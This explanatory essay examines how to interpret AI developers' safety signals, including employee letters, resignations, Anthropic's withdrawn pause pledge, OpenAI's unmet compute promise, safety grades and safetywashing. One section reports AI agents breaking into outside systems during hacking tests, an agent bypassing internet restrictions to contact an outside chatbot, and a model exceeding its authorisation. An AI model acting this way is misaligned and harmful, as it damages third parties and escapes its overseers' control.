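Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's statement, quoted by thezvi, mentioned that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so at least some signatures came before the endorsement. Those early signers couldn't point to official approval, but they may well have known who else was signing. The list included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and few employees would expect trouble for signing alongside their boss. Anyone who signed after the endorsements risked almost nothing.

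If an endorsement makes signing safer, people whose employers hadn't endorsed the letter should have hidden their names more often. Google fits this pattern. Coverage that week mentioned endorsements only from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google had the highest share of anonymous signatories. Meta doesn't fit, although 62 people are too few to show much. Anthropic's staff also hid their names more often than OpenAI's. Some people probably hid their names just to avoid online abuse.

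An endorsement could also pressure staff to sign, but about nine in ten at Anthropic didn't, so the pressure can't have been overwhelming. Their decision not to sign isn't good evidence of indifference, because some may never have seen the letter and others may have thought it too weak.

The wording also limits what a signature can reveal. Like the phrase "we are cautious" in Crawford and Sobel's model, a signature covers a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website that the world was "locked in a deadly race", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, but his colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead. The Decoder noted that Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, signed without knowing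 what form the tools should take.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI is likely to destroy civilisation, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He singled out the claim that society "may need" the option to buy time, and said that getting signatures usually requires such hedging. Thezvi agreed that the text was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was right, because stronger wording would have lost important signatories. Both could be correct, since the soft wording helped show the government that concern was widespread but made the letter less useful for predicting what any one signatory would do.

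The endorsements give outsiders little further evidence of the companies' intentions. The letter is a request for Washington to act, so a developer could support it without changing its own plans. Also, once a company has backed the letter, its employees' signatures are no longer independent evidence that the company is worried.

Employees take a bigger risk when they sign against their employer's wishes. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* described a letter earlier that year that urged limits on military AI. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept a US government arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Staff who signed under their own names were opposing a possible contract, which is good evidence that they cared. Their protest revealed little about their employers beyond the staff's belief that the companies might agree to the arrangement.

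### Leaving before the equity vests

Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei both signed the July list. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September, and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His accusation covered both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon's resignation showed that he and Amodei were prepared to act differently, which their signatures had not revealed.

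Resigning also cost Coxon his first shares in Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at the company for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. If he had waited two more months, he could have taken the shares and then given the same warning. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably with their stock. Nobody has published what Coxon's shares would have been worth, but Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market.

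Giving up shares also counters the suspicion that such warnings are hype for investors. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he could in theory profit if Anthropic suffered. But he attacked both companies, and a slowdown would hurt both.

Attention is a more plausible hidden benefit. His post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, which anyone who wanted to become a well-known campaigner would have welcomed. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* noted that Anthropic's prospectus was due three weeks later, so a warning in September was likely to get more notice than one in November. But he could hardly have counted on that many views, while the shares were almost certain. His departure is strong evidence that he believes what he wrote.

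That doesn't make his beliefs correct, and it is weaker evidence about Anthropic. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. This is his most useful statement about Anthropic's conduct, and it is credible because it weakens his own case. He was worried about the future, when he expected the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. Outsiders can assess that argument about incentives without him, and four months is not long to learn how a company makes decisions.

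A single resignation would reveal little about a large company's sincerity, even if the person had worked there for years. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1 in 1,000 employees resigns publicly over safety each year at a sincere company and 2 in 1,000 do at an insincere one. With 5,000 staff each, the companies can expect about 5 and 10 such resignations a year. At least one is almost certain at both, so learning of one would barely change a 40% estimate that a company is sincere. If the rates were instead 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one would be 22% at the sincere company and 39% at the insincere one, and the estimate would fall to 27%.

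A developer that is sincere about safety might have more resignations over safety than one that is not, because a reputation for caution attracts worried people, and they are the ones who resign over it. A developer that never hired such people would have no resignations of this kind.

Researchers who stay may be just as worried as those who resign. According to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI with human values. This admission also deserves some weight because it was awkward to make weeks before a prospectus. The same belief that led Coxon to resign led the alignment lead to keep working on the problem.

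Resignations are even harder to interpret when the person doesn't give a clear reason. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that referred to the poets Rilke and Stafford and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that many commentators suggested compromises on safety had driven him out. They may be right, but such a broad warning is weak evidence of what happened at Anthropic.

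Some employees can't explain themselves freely. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered a 2024 open letter by 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, who wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, who then posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". According to an Associated Press report on KSL, the company replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Being fired doesn't show what a person would have given up by choice. But whichever side is right, colleagues who saw this now have more reason to keep quiet, and outsiders have less reason to take their silence as approval.

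## What a withdrawn pledge shows about the original intention

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped the promise, and some critics concluded that it had never really meant it. The argument usually goes like this:

1. The developer promised to pause.
2. It dropped the promise when keeping it became expensive.
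3. Developers that mean such a promise don't drop it for that reason.
4. So the developer never meant it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the third is doubtful. Many people mean their wedding vows and later divorce. Once a company drops a promise, outsiders have a fairly good answer to whether it would keep that promise under pressure, but what its leaders planned when they made it is a separate question.

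Suppose 100 companies promise to pause, and half of them mean it. When the promise becomes expensive to keep, 15 of the 50 companies that meant it drop it, as do 40 of the 50 that didn't. So 15 of the 55 companies that drop the promise, or 27%, meant it. If 30 of the companies that meant it drop it instead of 15, the figure rises to 43%. The third premise assumes that no company that meant its promise would drop it.

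A well-meaning company might drop a promise to pause because it only ever planned to pause under certain conditions, because circumstances changed, or because different people took charge. Anthropic has published enough versions of its policy to test all three explanations.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models by level of danger and required stricter safeguards at each level. The company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safeguards for the next level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

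The 2023 policy made little allowance for competition. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. A footnote added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models wouldn't make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the pause but had a larger exception, also in a footnote. If another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

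Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general promise with narrower ones that depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This promise applies only to a model powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

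| Situation when safeguards aren't ready | 2023 policy | October 2024 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor lacks them | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |

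The case in the last row matters most because Anthropic would lose the most customers by pausing then. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing". This promise would be hard to break, because Anthropic could strongly consider pausing and still decide against it.

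*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections when it withdrew the promise. The company also took on new duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it is hard to tell when a model has become dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic said it had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

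The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and said some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which found in a report that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Its central argument was that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

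Competition could be a good reason to drop the promise to pause and still be an awkward one for Anthropic to give. The company already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it wrote its policy as though it would pause regardless of what they did.

### Conditions, circumstances and people

A plan to pause only if competitors do the same is a real intention, and a company with such a plan can keep building without changing its mind. Holden Karnofsky, who helps with Anthropic's safety strategy and argued for the new version of its scaling policy, offers a defence of this kind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic had always flagged in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He had also recommended such escape clauses in an earlier report on similar commitments.

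Karnofsky probably thought of the promise as conditional. The 2023 text is harder to read that way, because it made an exception for a dangerous competitor only in an extreme emergency. Even the 2024 exception required a particular competitor to be at or near a threshold without matching safeguards. Anthropic doesn't claim in version 3.0 that this had happened. It describes a situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, and says this "has not yet arisen".

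Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied to resist the Sirens. He added that none had said it depended on other companies adopting similar policies.

Evan Hubinger was one of the employees who had defended the policy in public. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, he answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it. After the withdrawal, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka responded that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

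A promise that a company is free to revise can still express what it plans to do, even though Habryka is right about the word "commitment". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the policy would one day force Anthropic to pause. Hubinger had little need to make that prediction unless he believed it, so it is some evidence that people inside the company took the promise seriously, though it doesn't establish what its leaders would have done.

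Changed circumstances explain part of the withdrawal. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the environment for policy and coordination would look like by now. Anthropic had hoped that once models became dangerous, governments would recognize this and help coordinate the response. That didn't happen, but the company may still have been sincere when it made the pledge.

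But Anthropic also says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. If its leaders already suspected in 2023 that the promise would work only with help from governments, they could have included that condition in it. By March 2025, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* already did not expect the company to pause if its safeguards were insufficient, and thought its presentation of the policy had been misleading in practice.

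The arrival of new people is a weaker explanation for the withdrawn pledge. Karnofsky hadn't yet joined Anthropic when it made the pledge, but Dario Amodei was already chief executive. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises TIME's report, says that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

Anthropic's leaders probably intended to pause in cases where they thought a pause would do some good, while letting people believe they would pause in every case the policy covered. This would explain both the employees' confidence and how easily the company dropped the promise. This account is less damning than the claim that nobody meant the promise, but people who took jobs at Anthropic because of the policy still have a fair complaint.

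The timing also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because a company that cared only about appearances could have kept the promise on its website until it was required to pause. Thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, still thanked it for announcing this in advance.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that raises a deeper problem for promises like Anthropic's. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He'll pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

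The money is harder to get than it looks, because by tomorrow afternoon you'll already have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know tonight that you'll have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you can intend to. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would be useful, and that they need a reason to do the thing itself.

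A promise to pause has a similar structure. The company gains trust and recruits when it makes the promise, and it keeps most of those gains whether or not it later pauses. If its leaders expected in 2023 that they would have overwhelming reasons not to pause, then on Kavka's view they could have hoped to pause or said they would, but they couldn't have intended to.

The puzzle therefore implies that whether the leaders sincerely intended to pause depends on what they expected. If they thought that other companies would follow them, or that a pause would be short, they had reason to expect pausing to make sense and could sincerely intend it. The financial planning they promised would be useful evidence, because a company that expected never to pause would have had little reason to set money aside for a pause. Outsiders can't see whether Anthropic did so.

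Kavka's billionaire pays only for a real intention, because he has a scanner that can tell whether an intention is real. Employees, customers and regulators don't have one, so a developer can get the reward just by seeming to intend to pause.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka in *Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle* (1998), arguing that it can be rational to intend to drink the toxin and then to drink it. He thought you should carry out such a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it, and here the money outweighs the stomach ache. A company that reasoned this way might keep a promise to pause for two weeks, but it might not keep a promise to pause for two years, because the longer pause could cost far more than the promise had brought in.

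### When a promise stops being worth keeping

Economists study a related problem called time inconsistency, in which the best plan today predictably stops being the best plan later. The standard account is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It announces that it will never build flood defences there, but people know it will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build anyway. The government could be sincere when it makes the announcement and still change its mind later, without anything unexpected happening.

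Suppose a developer gains 5 from being trusted to pause and would lose 20 by pausing. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it will ever have to pause, its expected loss from keeping the promise is 4. Making the promise and keeping it is then worth 1 more to the developer than making no promise, so it may sincerely prefer that plan.

Once people trust a developer, its incentives to keep or withdraw a promise to pause change. Suppose that openly withdrawing the promise in advance would harm the developer by 8 units through bad publicity, while breaking the promise when a pause is due would harm it by 15. As its models become more powerful, the chance that it will have to pause rises from 20% to 60%.

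| Chance that a pause will fall due | Average cost of keeping the promise | Cost of withdrawing it now | Average cost of waiting, then breaking it if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 9 |

At first, the company loses least by leaving the promise in place and breaking it if necessary. When a pause becomes likely, it loses least by withdrawing the promise before anyone can accuse it of breaking its word, so keeping the promise is never its best option. Outsiders who foresaw this would not have trusted the company in the first place, and it would have lost the 5 it gained from their trust.

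If withdrawing or breaking the promise instead meant a loss of 25, keeping it would mean the smallest loss in both rows. A developer that wants people to believe its promise should therefore want a severe penalty for breaking it. Kavka's rules don't let you sign a contract that punishes you for refusing the toxin, but a developer can sign a contract that punishes it for breaking its promise. Anthropic's policy instead let its board change the promise after consulting the trustees who help choose the board.

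That left the penalty to public opinion, and a promise ties its maker's hands only if somebody punishes the breach. The people who cared most about the promise did criticise Anthropic, but many of them didn't want it to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should answer for having made it. Thezvi wrote that essentially nobody wanted the company to pause purely because it had said it would. Investors and customers had even less reason to object.

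Anthropic did lose some credibility. Thezvi now treats its remaining commitments as statements of intent, which will make it harder for the company to reassure people like him next time. That harms Anthropic, but apparently much less than a long pause would have.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's best-known safety promise should have been easier to keep. In July 2023, the company set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

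Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount, citing about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. They said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

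The promise was vague enough to leave OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI hadn't said whether the team would get an equal share of the computing power each year or most of it near the end of the four years, and outsiders couldn't check how much the team used. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI was saving the computing power for later when it was closing the team meant to use it.

The three explanations work less well here than they do for Anthropic. OpenAI's promise had no condition about competitors. Fast-growing demand for its products made computing power more valuable, but OpenAI's total supply was growing too. The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total shrank as the supply grew. If the supply doubled, the promise would take up 10% of it.

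A change in personnel is a somewhat better explanation. Sutskever lost his board seat after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, so he had less power to defend the promise from then on. He and Leike probably meant it, but Altman was chief executive throughout.

OpenAI also never announced that it was withdrawing the promise. The public learned about the shortfall from anonymous sources and a resignation. Quietly failing to keep a promise that was already due is stronger evidence against a sincere original intention than Anthropic's open withdrawal. But OpenAI could also have failed because its managers never agreed on who should give up their chips.

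### Grades for companies that weakened their promises

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

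For the index, seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on six areas of safety. They used 37 indicators, covering evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. The scorecard from the Future of Life Institute gives these results:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
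| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The four companies that weakened their promises also have the four best grades. These facts are compatible because a company has to make a promise before it can weaken it. The institute says that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and it recommends that Mistral publish a full one. Judging companies only by their withdrawals would rank DeepSeek above Anthropic and give other developers a good reason never to promise anything.

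The index is also a rough measure of the penalty for withdrawing. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ in the previous edition, before it dropped its promise, and did so again in this one, although the reviewers may have marked it down for the withdrawal and up for something else.

The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that the institute launched in February 2026. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

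These interests matter more for the grades than for the finding about promises, which anyone can check against the published policies. Anthropic's documents clearly support that finding. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

Four competitors weakened similar promises, so each withdrawal reveals less about the company than it would have if that company had acted alone. All four faced the same competitive pressure, and each retreat made the next one less embarrassing. If one of them had kept an unconditional promise while the other three dropped theirs, that would have been more revealing.

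### Pauses without a promise

Within months, two of the four companies had halted some of their work. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August.

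Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The policy it adopted in February did not require this pause, because it promised delays only in situations that depended on Anthropic's competitors.

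OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that an agent had got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

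OpenAI failed to deliver computing power it had promised, and later halted training even though it had weakened its promise to do so. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, then paused some of its work six months later. Someone relying only on the companies' promises would have expected OpenAI to deliver the computing power in 2023, and might not have expected either company to halt any work in 2026.

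The pauses are still fairly weak evidence of restraint. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has good reason to stop and find out why, even if it cares only about lawsuits and angry customers. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because it gave up revenue from a finished model, but a model that exceeds its authority is also hard to sell to businesses.

The summer's pauses were also much less demanding than the promise Anthropic had dropped. They followed accidents, and those with a known length lasted weeks. The promise could have required Anthropic to stop before any accident, for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, while competitors carried on. Still, the pauses show that a developer can briefly stop some of its training alone without disaster, which makes it harder to argue that unilateral pauses are never practical.

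Thezvi has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Several weeks without its riskier training environments probably doesn't meet that condition. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic held back a model it could sell, and that had not yet harmed anyone, for months while a competitor sold something similar.

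## How signals are faked and misread

A developer can seem more careful than it is without telling a lie. It can copy what careful companies do, publish a policy that its staff ignore, report only its good results, or have its views repeated by people the public trusts more. It can also make vague statements, like those in Crawford and Sobel's model. But an outsider who has learned to look for these tricks may start to see them in companies that aren't using any.

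### How to look careful

Some poisonous frogs are brightly coloured, and predators learn to avoid them. Harmless frogs with the same colours are protected too, but Rosenstock notes that they make the colours a less reliable warning. Companies can similarly copy each other's ethics programmes. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes technology companies publishing AI principles, hiring in-house ethicists and forming ethics councils. Some of these companies were surely sincere, but once customers and regulators expect AI principles, insincere companies will publish them too.

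A copied policy may have no effect on the company's work. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes how ethics can be reduced to values pages and lists of principles while decisions are based on product plans and release schedules. Similarly, OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power it promised its safety team. A gap between promises and practice need not start as deception, since the people who write a policy are often not the ones who have to carry it out.

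Rosenstock observes that leaving out bad results is so common that people usually call it business as usual rather than deception. It can still badly mislead people. Suppose a safe model passes any given safety test 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 60% of the time, and the results are independent. If an outsider picks three tests in advance and the model passes them all, a 40% belief that the model is safe rises to 69%. If the company instead runs ten tests and publishes three that the model passed, the outsider learns almost nothing, because even an unsafe model passes at least three out of ten about 99% of the time.

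*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) describes a possible example, though it concerns capability rather than safety. In April 2026, Meta published figures that placed its first Muse Spark model fourth on one index, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders. In October, it claimed that a new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work, but it published no benchmarks. Meta's chief AI officer told doubters to try the model. The example is weak because outsiders don't know whether Meta had any bad results to leave out, although a company with good scores usually has a reason to publish them.

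### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Companies can also gain credibility by sending a signal through academic or government channels, which Rosenstock calls "laundering" it. People expect scholars and officials to inform them, so they listen less suspiciously than they would to a press release. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) reports that Google, Microsoft and other companies fund many of the scholars who write about technology policy and ethics, and that these scholars often don't disclose the funding.

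The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI are an example from government. They carry the Commission's name but not that of an industry lobby group that reportedly influenced them. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group of 52 experts who worked on the text for nine months, complained in slides for a European Parliament event that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines, or things nobody should do with AI. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Ursula Pachl, who took part in the discussions, said that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. The lobbyist declined to comment.

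Both accounts come from people who were unhappy with the outcome, and a group that includes industry will naturally produce compromises. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes Metzinger as saying that he wasn't proud of the text but that it was the best in the world on its subject.

Metzinger nevertheless called the process ethical white-washing. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on passages that never reached the final version, quotes his claim that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". This is now usually called ethics washing. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. This definition depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* applies the term to cases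 where ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. That is easier to investigate, because outsiders can look for anything the company has given up for its principles.

The terms "ethics washing" and "safetywashing" are modelled on greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental work to distract people from its pollution. Safetywashing means presenting work or promises as safety measures to gain trust without changing conduct to match. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) was an early explanation of the word, though one reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018.

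Safetywashing is harder to prove than greenwashing. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a factory's emissions, but experts disagree about how to make advanced AI safe. A company accused of safetywashing can often reply, perhaps sincerely, that its critics prefer a different approach.

### Why deception lasts

Faked signals work for a surprisingly long time. If companies with AI principles behave no better than companies without them, people should eventually stop being impressed, and companies should stop adopting such principles.

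Rosenstock uses a bag of rice to explain part of why faked signals keep working. A customer who finds only 2 kg in a bag labelled 5 kg blames the seller rather than concluding that "5 kg" now means 2 kg. He goes on trusting other labels, which is sensible as long as most sellers are honest. If weighing a bag costs him 10 cents' worth of effort and a short bag costs him $3, he should start weighing them only when more than one bag in 30 is short. A few dishonest sellers can therefore benefit from the honest sellers' reputation indefinitely. Similarly, a developer that exaggerates its safety testing benefits when its competitors report their tests truthfully.

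Small abuses also last longer than large ones. Customers quickly notice if they get 2 kg instead of 5 kg, but a seller has more freedom with a vague measure such as a "unit" or a "bushel". Rosenstock compares this to shrinkflation, in which a packet shrinks slightly but the price stays the same. If "safety-tested" once meant that outside experts had examined a model for six weeks, a company could cut this to four weeks, then to two, then use its own staff. By the time customers have adjusted to one change, the company has made the next. People keep relying on the phrase because it is still informative, though less than it used to be.

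Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and Rosenstock argues that this gap is especially wide in AI because the most advanced knowledge accumulates inside companies. Outsiders therefore depend on the companies to tell them which results matter. They may also underestimate how common deception is, since they learn only of the exposed cases.

### Goodhart's law

People who notice that a signal is reliable often start to reward it, which can make it unreliable. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In a well-known story that Rosenstock retells, British colonial officials who wanted fewer cobras offered a bounty for dead ones, so people began to breed cobras. They could collect the bounty without reducing the number of snakes.

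The same thing can happen to a pledge. Suppose a government starts to favour companies that have made the demanding pledge from the earlier example, which raised belief in a developer's sincerity to 82%. If enough insincere companies then make the pledge, it becomes as uninformative as the popular one, even though no company has become less sincere.

Safety benchmark scores can also mislead. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper that shares its title with Scholl's post, found that around half of AI safety benchmarks often measure something closely tied to a model's general capability and the computing power used to train it. Scores for truthfulness, for example, rose strongly with capability. If customers reward such scores, a developer can raise them by building a more powerful model and then present the improvement as progress on safety. Scores for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, worsened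 as capability rose, so a developer that improves them has probably done something besides making its model more capable.

Attempts to prevent safetywashing can also encourage it. In reply to Scholl, the commenter Dan H recommended a questionnaire asking researchers who claim that their work reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe to explain how. Another reader worried that widespread use of such forms would mostly increase safetywashing, because many more researchers would learn to talk about safety whether or not their work had much to do with it.

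A signal can also lose its meaning when it becomes easier to fake. Rosenstock gives the example of lecturers, who treated a good essay as a sign of learning until ChatGPT let students produce one without learning anything. One remedy she suggests is to set work that students can't do well without learning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was fairly hard to fake for a similar reason.

### Meta, xAI and the EU's code of practice

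Outsiders can also misread a company that isn't trying to fool them. For example, signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, looks like a sign of good character, and refusing to sign looks like a sign of bad character.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Thirteen independent experts drafted it. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced models. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the code.

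Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the EU's AI Code of Practice created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. He also thought it would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on it (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Two weeks later, xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach (Shah, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

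Companies that signed the EU's AI code of practice also had doubts. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Google agreed to sign while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

Signing brings legal advantages that have little to do with conscience. The European Commission describes them in its *General FAQ* and in a separate set of answers.

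| | A company that signs | A company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that it obeys the AI Act | Can rely on the code | Must find another way and explain it, for example by comparing its measures with the code's |
| Attention from the EU's AI Office | Mainly checks on whether it follows the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to its models |
| The first year, until August 2026 | Counts as acting in good faith even if it hasn't yet done everything | No such promise |

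A company that signs only some chapters gets these advantages only for those chapters. It can also withdraw its signature at any time. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act, whether or not they signed.

An insincere company therefore had good reasons to sign. Signing would save its lawyers some work, get it a year of patience from the regulator and leave it free to withdraw later. A sincere company could have refused because its lawyers disliked the text. Suppose 70% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would sign. If we initially thought a company was 40% likely to be sincere, signing would raise that estimate to 44%, and refusing would lower it to 33%. These figures are invented, but it is hard to argue for a much larger gap between the two groups when the advantages of signing are open to everyone.

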